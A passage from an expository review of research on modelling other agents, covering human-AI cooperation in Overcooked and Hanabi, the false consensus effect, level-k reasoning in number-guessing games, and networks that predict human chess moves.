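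A fourth program trained with a model of a person. To build the model, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games per kitchen played by pairs of people, then used half the recordings to train a network to copy what people did in each situation. They used the other half to train a second network, which stood in for a human partner in the tests.

The self-play and population programs scored very well with copies of themselves. With the stand-in for a human, they struggled to match a network that imitated people, while the program that had trained with a human model did much better. Some drop was inevitable because the stand-in played worse than a trained program. But Carroll and colleagues also trained a program directly with the stand-in, and it scored far higher with that partner than the self-play programs did. The partner's weakness therefore explains only part of their drop.

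Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three programs. The program trained with a human model scored higher than the self-play and population programs in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play), though smaller than with the stand-in. This analysis left out 41 games in which people did not try to cooperate, often because they were getting in the program's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

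The self-play programs made mistakes when their human partners did not act as the programs had learned to expect. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top one, so it waited for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other. In the ring, it usually expected everyone to move in one direction for a given part of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned the program's habits during the game and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the gap was smaller with real people.

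Carroll and colleagues also used a score based on likelihood to measure how well each program predicted people's moves. The self-play and population programs did badly, and the imitation networks did much better. The self-play programs so often gave almost no probability to the move a person made that they had to count every probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep the calculation from breaking down. The model that was certain about the chess player's openings got a likelihood of zero for the same reason.

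A model of a person's habits can also hurt a program's performance if the program relies on it too rigidly. Carroll and colleagues gave a planner the first imitation network as its model of its partner, then paired it with the second network. Although the two networks were trained on similar data, the planner and its partner often got stuck repeating the same actions for the rest of the game, and scored little or nothing. When the planner had an exact model of its partner, it did well.

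### Training with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Because the imitation network behaved more erratically than a trained program, training with it may have helped by exposing the program to more situations, whether or not the network resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, later got better results without using any human data in training.

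In a method called fictitious co-play, Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 programs separately through self-play. Each program started from different random settings, so it could develop its own arbitrary conventions, such as which side to pass on in a corridor. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each program, then trained a new program to cooperate with all 96 versions. These partners did not learn while the new program trained, so it had to adapt to them.

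In a study with 114 people, teams with the co-play program delivered more soup than teams with a self-play program, a population program or a program trained with a human model. People also preferred playing with the co-play program. Some participants noticed that certain partners moved around them, while others stayed stuck until the participant got out of the way.

Training with the less skilled versions made a large difference. With an imitation of a human player, the co-play program delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for a program that had trained only with the fully trained versions. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. So self-play programs fail with people partly because they have never played with a beginner, and partly because they have learned different conventions.

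Knowledge of people may still be useful despite this result. Strouse and colleagues built their human models from only five recorded games per kitchen, which they also split between training and testing. They suggested combining varied partners with human-like ones.

All 96 partners had been trained to deliver as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where this shared goal causes trouble. Tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup there, so programs trained for the highest score cook only onions. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the co-play program spoils it. The program has trained with partners that differ in skill and habits, but never with one that had a different goal.

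Another approach is to deliberately make the training partners' conventions differ, as Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) did in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. In the ring kitchen, people scored higher with the program trained this way than with an expert human partner. When the conventions called for different actions, the ordinary self-play convention was suitable only about half the time.

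### Arbitrary conventions in Hanabi

Suppose two strangers who cannot communicate must each pull one of ten unlabelled levers. They score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use this game to show what is wrong with self-play, in which a program trains with a copy of itself. Such a program settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 every time. Another program, trained separately, will probably settle on a different lever, and then the two score nothing. If both choose at random among the nine, they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both chose the 0.9 lever, they would score 0.9 every time, and they could do so without communicating because it is the only lever that both can single out.

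Other-Play makes a program learn this by randomly relabelling the game for each player during training, in ways that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Shuffling the nine equal levers makes a rule such as "always pull the third lever" nearly worthless, but the 0.9 lever keeps its label. Self-play maximises J(π<sup>1</sup>, π<sup>2</sup>), the expected score when the two halves of a strategy π play together, while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π<sup>1</sup>, φ(π<sup>2</sup>)) over all the permitted relabellings φ. The program still projects, since it trains with a partner that reasons as it does, but that partner may no longer make the same arbitrary choices.

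Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to build five stacks in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so the researchers shuffled them during training. They trained 12 programs with each method and scored each program playing with itself and with the other 11. Some programs also had to predict which of their own cards were safe to play or discard.

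| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look equally good if judged only by their self-play scores. In one badly matched pair of self-play programs, the first used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second interpreted it as "play your second card".

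Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. When the two programs were compared on the same deck, the Other-Play program did better in 15 cases out of 20 and tied in two. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with separately trained programs of the same design, so a program can cooperate well with other programs and still do badly with people.

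Other-Play needs as input the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and finding these can take an impractical amount of computing. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got competitive results without these relabellings by training a series of programs, each to respond to the one before. Shuffling colours also cannot remove a convention that treats all colours alike, such as one Other-Play program's use of any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a wider set of transformations, including some that are not relabellings. Hanabi programs trained with 11 of these averaged 23.59 points when paired with transformed versions of themselves, which is a less demanding test than playing with people.

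### Training across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single program to play in every kitchen, because it might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their programs trained only by self-play, but in many different kitchens, and they cooperated with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen. So earlier self-play programs may have struggled with new partners partly because they trained in a single kitchen, where they could rely on habits, such as always using the top pot, that fail when the pots move.

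Other habits can persist when the surroundings change. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task in which two players score only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Programs trained by self-play with the goals in many positions learned to reach them anywhere, but still did worse with unfamiliar partners. A private rule such as "go to the goal on the left" would work wherever the goals were. Programs trained with varied partners as well as varied positions scored about twice as much when both were new.

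For Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues also trained their program to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it can only do well by predicting its partner's next action. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than five earlier kinds of program, although four of the five had trained in the kitchens used for the test. The participants also rated it the most adaptable.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the program's internal activity and found that it reflected the partner's skill, more clearly as the game went on. This affected what the program did when, for example, a nearby pot held one onion and another pot held two. With a well-trained partner, the program tended to put its onion in the nearby pot, where the partner could add the third. With a weak partner, it tended to add the third onion to the fuller pot itself. This is a simple form of psychological modelling,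 but they acknowledge that it captures a partner's general skill better than the partner's particular intentions.

### The false consensus effect

People also use themselves to predict others. In a standard experiment, participants choose between two options and then estimate what share of other people would choose each one. Those who chose the first option usually give a higher estimate for it than those who chose the second. Ross, Greene and House named this the false consensus effect in 1977. People can show the effect even when they think they are in the minority. *Innovative Techniques for Estimating Illegal Activities in a Human-Wildlife-Management Conflict* notes, for example, that smokers give higher estimates of how many people smoke than non-smokers do. A meta-analysis of 155 tests, cited in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, found the effect highly reliable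 and moderate in size.

However, a correlation between people's own answers and their predictions does not prove that they are projecting. In *Reconstructing individual responses to direct questions*, participants answered 27 true-or-false questions and estimated how many other people would answer "true" to each. Their estimates were 1.2 standard deviations higher for questions they had answered "true" themselves. But the questions included ordinary statements, to which 70% of answers were "true", and bizarre ones, to which 13% were. If every participant had known these percentages and simply reported them, without projecting, the average estimate across these two types of question would still have been 63% after a "true" answer and 31% after a "false" one, because most of the "true" answers were to ordinary statements.

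Comparing answers to a single question removes this problem, but others remain. Smokers may know more smokers than non-smokers do, so their estimates may reflect the people around them. Some people may also have started smoking because they thought most people did, in which case the prediction influenced the behaviour.

Relying on oneself can also be sound reasoning. Suppose I know nothing about how people choose between A and B, and consider every possible split equally likely. If k out of n people in a sample chose A, the best estimate of the share who would choose A is (k + 1)/(n + 2). My own choice is a sample of one, so I should estimate 67% if I chose A and 33% if I chose B. Two people who chose differently could therefore reason perfectly and still disagree by 33 percentage points. If both had also seen 20 other people split evenly, their estimates should be 52% and 48%. People make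 an error if they give their own choice more weight than another person's, and the standard experiment doesn't test for this.

The calculation assumes that I am typical of the group I am predicting. A self-play Hanabi program is very different from a typical person who plays the game.

Researchers can get better evidence of projection by controlling what participants know. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* describes an experiment by Birch and Bloom about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to one of three other containers and then rearranges all four. Some participants learned that the violin was now in the red container, while others learned only that it had moved to another container. All participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container. Vicki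 knew equally little in both versions, but knowing the violin's location biased participants' estimates.

*Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind* (Roth, Marsella and Barsalou, 2022) reports a less clear result. Sixty people watched a figure search a maze for a book and predicted which way it would turn next. One group never saw where the book was, another saw it briefly, and a third saw it throughout. People who had seen the book tended to predict a turn towards it, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.101). The groups' explanations did differ (p = 0.004). People who had not seen the book mostly reasoned from the figure's point of view, while those who had seen it mostly reasoned from their own. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in the predictions.

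One theory of why people use knowledge that they know the other person lacks is that they start from their own point of view, as Gordon holds, but stop adjusting it too soon. *Default egocentrism* proposes another theory, that the brain represents one's own attitudes and other people's in overlapping ways, which makes it easy to answer "what do I think?" in place of "what do they think?" If the first theory is right, people should predict better when they have more chance to adjust. The people in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens did adjust, and learned within a single game which way their partner would go.

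## Number-guessing games: how many steps ahead people think

Predicting others by asking what you would do in their place gets harder when their choices depend on what they expect you to do. In one game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If five players name 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the average is 30, so the player who named 20 wins. To choose well, a player has to predict the average while everyone else is trying to predict it too.

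Economists call this a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936. Entrants had to pick the face closest to the average preference of all entrants.

### Why the equilibrium is zero

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Suppose the highest number anyone names is 60. The average is then at most 60, so two-thirds of it is at most 40, and whoever named 60 would have had a better chance with a lower number. The same argument rules out every highest number above 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. Nagel (1995) gives a similar proof in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*.

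A player can also reach 0 by elimination. The average cannot exceed 100, so the winning number cannot exceed 66.7, and a rational player has no reason to guess higher. If she believes that the others are rational too, she expects an average of at most 66.7 and has no reason to guess above 44.4. If she also believes that they believe this about each other, the limit falls to 29.6. Each further level of belief lowers it by another third, to 19.8 and so on towards 0.

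Each cut in the limit requires another layer of belief about the other players. Even a player who works out the equilibrium should name 0 only if she expects almost everyone else to name a number close to 0.

### What people choose

Nagel had 67 people play the two-thirds version in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. Their first-round average was 36.7, so the best choice was about 24.5. Nobody named 0, which would have been further from that target than any number from 1 to 48.

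The choices clustered loosely around 33, which is two-thirds of 50, and 22, which is two-thirds of 33. Nagel also ran a version in which the winner had to be closest to half the average, and the clusters were then near 25 and 12.5. Because the clusters moved when the rule changed, people were probably calculating from 50 rather than picking numbers they liked. In both versions, almost half of the choices were near the first or second step of this calculation, and only 6% to 10% were at the third step or beyond.

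In 1997, researchers ran the two-thirds game in three newspapers and magazines. Readers had one or two weeks to enter and could win prizes such as a pair of business-class air tickets. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the results.

| Publication | Entries | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times (UK) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
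| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

All three sets of entries had peaks near 33 and 22, as in the classroom, but they also had a peak at the equilibrium (in Expansión, 1, the lowest number allowed). Readers may have reasoned further because they had more time and larger prizes, but they also chose whether to enter and could talk to each other, and some colluded. The Financial Times had printed the example in which 20 wins, which may have drawn its readers towards low numbers. In the explanations readers sent in, Nagel and colleagues found nobody who had stopped after exactly four steps.

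Nagel's classroom groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The numbers they chose fell, and in one group the median went from 33 to 29, 14 and 10. The most common choice stayed about two steps below the previous round's average, so the fall doesn't show that players were reasoning more deeply each time. Nagel found a simpler rule that fitted 73% of the changes on average: players who had cut too little from the previous average cut more the next time, and players who had cut too much cut less. A group can therefore approach an equilibrium without anyone in it working out what the equilibrium is.

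### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Nagel's account of the first round is an early version of what economists now call level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and may name any number, so level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and names 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and names 22.2, and players at the next two levels name 14.8 and 9.9.

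This is psychological modelling because it predicts what people will do by assuming their reasoning is limited. It also assumes that players have a strange view of each other. A level-3 player expects everyone else to think exactly one step less than she does, and overlooks the possibility that some aren't thinking ahead at all. People who show the false consensus effect, by contrast, expect others to be like them.

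Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) changed this assumption in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. In their model, a player still believes that nobody thinks as far ahead as she does, but she accounts for all the lower levels in their true proportions. The share of players at level k is e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>k</sup>/k!, a Poisson distribution whose only parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. Values of τ between 1 and 2 fitted nearly 100 games, so Camerer, Ho and Chong suggested 1.5 as a general guess.

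With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 players at level 1 for each player at level 0. A two-step thinker assumes everyone else is in one of these two groups, so she believes 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and names two-thirds of that, 26.7. The same calculation gives the later rows of this table.

| Steps | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Number named, level-k | Number named, cognitive hierarchy |
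|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, extra steps of thinking soon make little difference to a player's guess. The model's average guess is 33.5, so even a player who thought without limit would guess about 22.3. The model's average is close to the 36.7 in Nagel's classrooms but well above the averages in the newspaper contests. The model also cannot produce the contests' peak at 0, because no level of player guesses 0.

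Both models depend heavily on what level-0 players do. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out that an assumption about level 0 also affects the predictions for every higher level, because the higher levels build on it. If people in the guessing game started from 100 instead of 50, the first two steps would be 66.7 and 44.4. Nagel checked this possibility, and it didn't fit the choices in the two-thirds version. Most other games have no obvious starting point like 50, and researchers usually assume that level-0 players choose at random.

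### Quantal response: costlier mistakes are rarer

People also make mistakes in carrying out their own reasoning. In a quantal response model, a player may choose any option, but is less likely to choose one that would cost her more. If a player expects to earn U(A) from option A and U(B) from option B, she chooses A with probability

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−λ[U(A) − U(B)]</sup>).

The precision, λ, measures how strongly differences in payoff affect a player's choice. If λ is 0, she picks either option with equal probability, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing the better one.

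The following game comes from an experiment in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives the player's own payoff first and the other person's second.

| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| You choose B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

If you think the other person is choosing at random, A is worth 23.5 on average and B is worth 24.5. With a precision of 0.1, you would choose B only 52% of the time, because it is better by just one point. If you think one step further, you assume that she thinks you are choosing at random, in which case she does better with C. If you are sure she will choose C, B is worth 34 and A only 17, and you choose B 85% of the time. If you allow for her making mistakes as often as you do, you expect C only 66% of the time, and your chance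 of choosing B falls to 65%.

In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone makes mistakes in this way and correctly allows for everyone else's. Like Nash equilibrium, it assumes that players' beliefs about each other are accurate, but it drops Nash equilibrium's other assumption, that players always choose the best option. The basic cognitive hierarchy model keeps that second assumption, so players choose the best option given their beliefs, but it allows those beliefs to be wrong.

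### Predicting choices in new games

A model with adjustable settings can fit old data well and still predict badly. In each of their tests, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, therefore fitted the models to nine-tenths of the games and computed the likelihood of people's choices in the remaining tenth. They combined ten earlier data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games.

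In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an option to which every Nash equilibrium gives a probability of zero, so the likelihood of the observed choices under Nash equilibrium was also zero. To make a comparison possible, Wright and Leyton-Brown assumed that people sometimes choose at random. In the version that fitted best, people did so well over half the time. It still predicted worse than every behavioural model in eight of the ten data sets. One of the two exceptions came from senior undergraduates in finance and accounting.

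The best of the published models was quantal level-k, which combines limited steps of reasoning with quantal mistakes. Models with only one of these features did worse overall, and which one did better depended on the data set. People therefore seem to have two distinct limitations.

Quantal level-k assigned the held-out choices a probability about 10<sup>109</sup> times as high as random guessing did. Each test covered nearly 1,400 choices, so the improvement was a factor of about 1.2 per choice. In a game with three options, that is roughly like giving the chosen option a 40% chance instead of 33%. Wright and Leyton-Brown also built a quantal version of the cognitive hierarchy, which predicted slightly better than quantal level-k with only two adjustable settings instead of five.

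Their results contradict the suggestion that people think 1.5 steps ahead on average. In the combined data, the best value of τ for the original cognitive hierarchy was almost certainly between 0.70 and 0.76. One reason could be that only level-0 players make mistakes in that model, so every unexplained choice counts as a failure to think ahead. But quantal level-k allows for mistakes separately, and it still put about 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Lowering τ from 1.5 to 0.73 makes little difference in the guessing game, where a two-step thinker would name 28.6 instead of 26.7.

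### What neural networks add

With only 142 games, a researcher cannot easily tell whether a model's errors are noise or a pattern that the theory misses. Zhu and colleagues collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games, each with two players and two options. Participants played 20 games against different people and saw no results until the end, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people who would choose each option. The network used only the eight payoffs and no theory of how people think. They then scored the other models by "completeness", where 0% means no better than random guessing and 100% means as good as the network. Every model in this table except Nash equilibrium and the network allows for risk aversion, a preference for safer payoffs.

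| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, with noisy choices | 82% |
| Two steps, with a separate belief about how noisy the other player is | 86% |
| The same, with a network adjusting both kinds of noise for each game | 96% |
| The same, with a network also adjusting the mix of steps | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 100% by definition |

The figure for Nash equilibrium overstates its accuracy. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in a preprint with the same title, explain that they based it only on how well the predictions tracked differences between games. Equilibrium had an average squared error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 for random guessing. An equilibrium often predicts that everyone will choose the same option, and when people split 60 to 40, that prediction is less accurate than an even split.

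The older theories do fairly well in this comparison. A model with one step of reasoning and a few fixed settings gets 82% of the way from random guessing to the network's accuracy. Most of the remaining gap arises because the model doesn't account for some games being harder than others. The 96% model uses a network to predict from the payoffs how noisy people's choices will be, and otherwise works as before. This makes its predictions easier to understand than those of the plain network or of language models trained on psychology experiments.

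Zhu and colleagues then found that people's choices were noisier when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or when the two players' largest payoffs were very unequal, and less noisy when an equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. An index built from such features explained about a third of the variation in noise. People also took longer over games that scored high on the index and felt less sure of their answers, but both correlations were weak (between 0.21 and 0.24).

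All these scores measure how well a model predicts the share of people who choose each option. Even if a model correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split, anyone who uses it to guess one person's choice will be wrong 40% of the time.

### One step further than the others

A player in these studies has a harder task than the researchers, because the people she is predicting are also predicting her, or at least players like her. How many steps ahead she should think depends on how many they think, and thinking too many can hurt her guess as much as thinking too few.

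In Nagel's classrooms, two-thirds of the average guess was 24.5. A level-2 player would have missed that target by 2.3, a level-1 player by 8.8 and a level-3 player by 9.7. Among Financial Times readers, the target was 12.6, so a level-3 player would have missed by only 2.2 and a level-2 player by 9.6. The rules were nearly the same, but the newspaper's readers guessed lower on average, so a player there had to think one step further to come closest.

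Overthinking can also turn a win into a loss. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors habitually plays rock. A player who notices this plays paper and wins, but one who credits the opponent with more thought expects paper, plays scissors, and loses to the rock.

If two players each insist on thinking one step further than the other, they never reach a stopping point, and programs that run each other can actually go on forever. In a zero-sum game, a player can protect herself by playing her equilibrium strategy, which in rock-paper-scissors means choosing at random, with each option equally likely. But she then can't exploit a predictable opponent, and in rock-paper-scissors programming competitions the random strategy gets only an average score. In the guessing game, the equilibrium strategy is to name 0, which doesn't protect her, since a player who does so among ordinary people nearly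 always loses.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested how much simulated players gain from reasoning about an opponent's view of them. The players competed in four zero-sum games, three of them versions of rock-paper-scissors and one a bidding game over five rounds. A first-order player considers what the opponent is trying to do by imagining itself in the opponent's position. A second-order player also considers that the opponent may be doing the same to it. Both clearly beat opponents that reasoned less deeply, but a third order added comparatively little. The general pattern was the same in all four games, including a version of rock-paper-scissors with five options, which the researchers added in case having only three limited the benefit of deeper reasoning.

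The program that won the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition used this kind of second-order reasoning. It looked for patterns in its opponent's play while allowing for the possibility that the opponent was looking for patterns in the program's play.

### Does a person's level carry over to other games?

A player who wants to think one step further than an opponent needs to know the opponent's level. Estimates of people's levels vary widely, so she may not be able to measure it in one game and rely on it in the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown's median estimate of τ was 1.43 for one early data set and below 1 for most of the others, and in the four games with more than five options per player it was only 0.22. Earlier researchers' estimates of the share of players at level 0 ranged from 0% to 37%. These comparisons involve different people as well as different games,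 and they don't follow individuals from one game to another, so they can't show how much of the variation comes from the people.

Different groups reason to different depths, even in the same game. Nagel and colleagues found that newspaper readers and game theorists often chose the equilibrium of the guessing game, while students in the lab rarely did.

Predictions carry over much better for a whole population playing similar games. Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,008 new people and 500 new two-option games. Without further training, the hybrid model that had scored 97% explained about 91% of the variation in people's choices across these games, as much as in the first experiment. The model that had scored 96% treated everyone as a two-step thinker in every game and varied only the noise. So someone predicting a crowd's choices in small games loses little by assuming one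 fixed depth, but a player facing a single opponent still has to find out how many steps ahead that person thinks.

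## Predicting the moves of human chess players

Chess players reveal much more about how they think than someone who plays a number-guessing game once. The website Lichess publishes its games along with both players' ratings, and researchers have trained programs on hundreds of millions of these games. They can test a program by having it predict the next move from any position and comparing its prediction with the move the player made. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

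One way to predict a person's move is to run a strong engine, such as Stockfish, and assume the person will play the move it picks. This is projection, and it can work because people also try to win. Since the engine is far stronger than they are, an obvious correction is to limit it to looking a few moves ahead, as chess sites do to offer people weaker opponents. A network trained on human games instead learns which moves people play, good or bad, and doesn't have to work out which move is best.

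### Maia and the weakened engines

A team from the University of Toronto, Cornell University and Microsoft built Maia to predict the moves of human players. According to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), the team adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that normally learns by playing against itself, and trained nine networks on human games. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one band of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Given a position, a network assigns a probability to every move, and training raises the probability of the move the person made. Maia predicts the move with the highest probability, without searching through possible continuations.

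To test the networks, the team drew 10,000 games from each band. They dropped each player's first five moves, because many people memorise openings. They also dropped moves made with less than 30 seconds left, which may be almost random. That left about 500,000 positions per band, and every network predicted the moves in every band.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) later ran engines and human-trained networks on the same positions, taken from the month the Maia team had used for its tests. The table shows how often each predicted the player's move. "Depth" is how many moves ahead Stockfish could look, and Maia-2 is a newer network.

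| Predictor | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Limiting Stockfish to depth 3 made it worse at predicting the moves of every group, including the weakest players, whom it was supposed to resemble. Both versions also predicted strong players better than weak ones. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports the same pattern at all eight depths the Maia team tried, from 1 to 15. Accuracy was lowest at depth 5 and slightly higher at depth 1.

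A depth limit stops an engine from calculating far ahead, but its short calculations remain nearly flawless. Beginners often have the opposite problem, and may follow a sensible general plan but overlook a bishop that is attacking their queen. Adding random moves doesn't make the engine err like a person, because people's bad moves usually have something attractive about them. In one of the Maia team's examples, White can push a pawn to threaten Black's queen, but this loses most of White's advantage. The networks trained on players rated 1100 to 1499 correctly predicted the push, while those for higher ratings predicted a stronger capture. Even when people made terrible blunders, Maia predicted the exact move about a quarter of the time.

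The team was surprised that each of the nine Maia networks was most accurate at a different rating. If weak players simply played good moves with random blunders mixed in, no amount of training would have captured an "1100-rated style". Their errors are therefore regular enough to predict, as psychological modelling requires. Audere's version of that strategy starts from what the modeller would do and then corrects it, whereas Maia has no best move to correct because it learned people's good moves and mistakes together.

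### From Maia-2 to Maia-3

Because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions can be inconsistent across skill levels. One network may predict that players at its level will find the right move, the next that slightly better players will miss it, and the next that still better players will find it. Tang and colleagues therefore built Maia-2 as a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with only 1% for the original networks. Changing the player's own rating changed Maia-2's predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating changed it at most 6% of the time.

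Maia-2 also assigned higher probabilities to the moves people actually played. The geometric mean of these probabilities was about 25%, compared with 21% for the best of the original networks.

Maia-2 uses only the current position. In principle this is enough to choose a good move, but a person's earlier moves may reveal a plan. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model built much like a language model that takes the whole game as input, as a sequence of moves. Allie predicts the next move, how long the player will think about it, and who will win. Its predicted thinking times correlated strongly with people's real ones (r = 0.70). It also resigned in 86% of the positions where people resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where they played on.

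Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Chessformer* that their network, Maia-3, predicted human moves substantially better when it received the last seven positions as well as the current one. They found no significant further improvement when they extended this history to 31 positions. They also changed the network's design so that it could represent how each piece moves across the board.

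The accuracy figures in these papers are easy to misread, because researchers can choose which games to test on. Maia-2 averaged 53.3% in Tang and colleagues' test, but those games were slower than the ones on which Maia-3 scored 57.1%. Monroe and colleagues ran Maia-3 on the same 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used to test Allie. The positions came from 2022 blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game. Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, rebuilt about 96% of that set from public records and reran several of the networks on it, along with his own.

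| Model | Allie test set | Johnson's rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| ChessMimic | | 56.2% |

The rebuilt set seems to be very slightly easier, so ChessMimic's 56.2% probably puts it just above Allie and clearly below the largest Maia-3. Maia-2 is barely better than the original Maia on this set, but it led by almost two points in Tang and colleagues' test. This is partly because their test compared Maia-2 with a single Maia network used for all players, while the comparison here uses the most suitable Maia network for each player.

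ChessMimic returns to a separate network for each of 14 rating bands, and also takes the player's remaining time into account. Johnson tested it on one random position from each of 4.8 million blitz games played in April 2026, after the period covered by its training data. ChessMimic was more accurate than Maia-2 in every band. The largest Maia-3 model was more accurate than both, and its accuracy rose from 51% for players rated below 1000 to 62% for those above 2200. Strong players are easier to predict, presumably because they find good moves more often, and most positions have few good moves and many bad ones.

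### Matching moves is not the same as matching strength

Search raised Allie's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and the benefit appeared at ratings of 2300 and above, but it made Allie play much better. Zhang and colleagues put several versions on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them and the Maia networks. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136. A version that always played its most probable move for a 2500-rated player did slightly better, at 2260. With search, Allie performed at 2528.

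The version with search examined more continuations in positions where it predicted a person would think for longer. A few such positions can decide a game, but accuracy gives each one the same weight as a routine move. A model can therefore predict most of an expert's moves and still play much worse than the expert if it gets the decisive moves wrong.

Johnson also trained networks to predict the result of a game from the position, the two ratings and both clocks. Given one position where the player to move went on to win and another where the player to move went on to lose, ChessMimic gave the eventual winner the better chance 78% of the time. The figure was 71% for a simple statistical model using ratings, clocks and the pieces on the board, and 56% for ratings alone. Lichess usually pairs people with opponents of similar strength, so ratings are little help in predicting who will win,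 but the next move is still fairly predictable. The reverse was true of the amateur's game against a strong engine, where the result was nearly certain but the moves were hard to predict.

### Why accuracy stops well short of 100%

Two players with the same rating may have different favourite openings and weaknesses, and one player may choose different moves on seeing the same position twice. Both kinds of variation limit the accuracy of any model whose only information about a player is their rating. This limit is hard to measure directly because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once.

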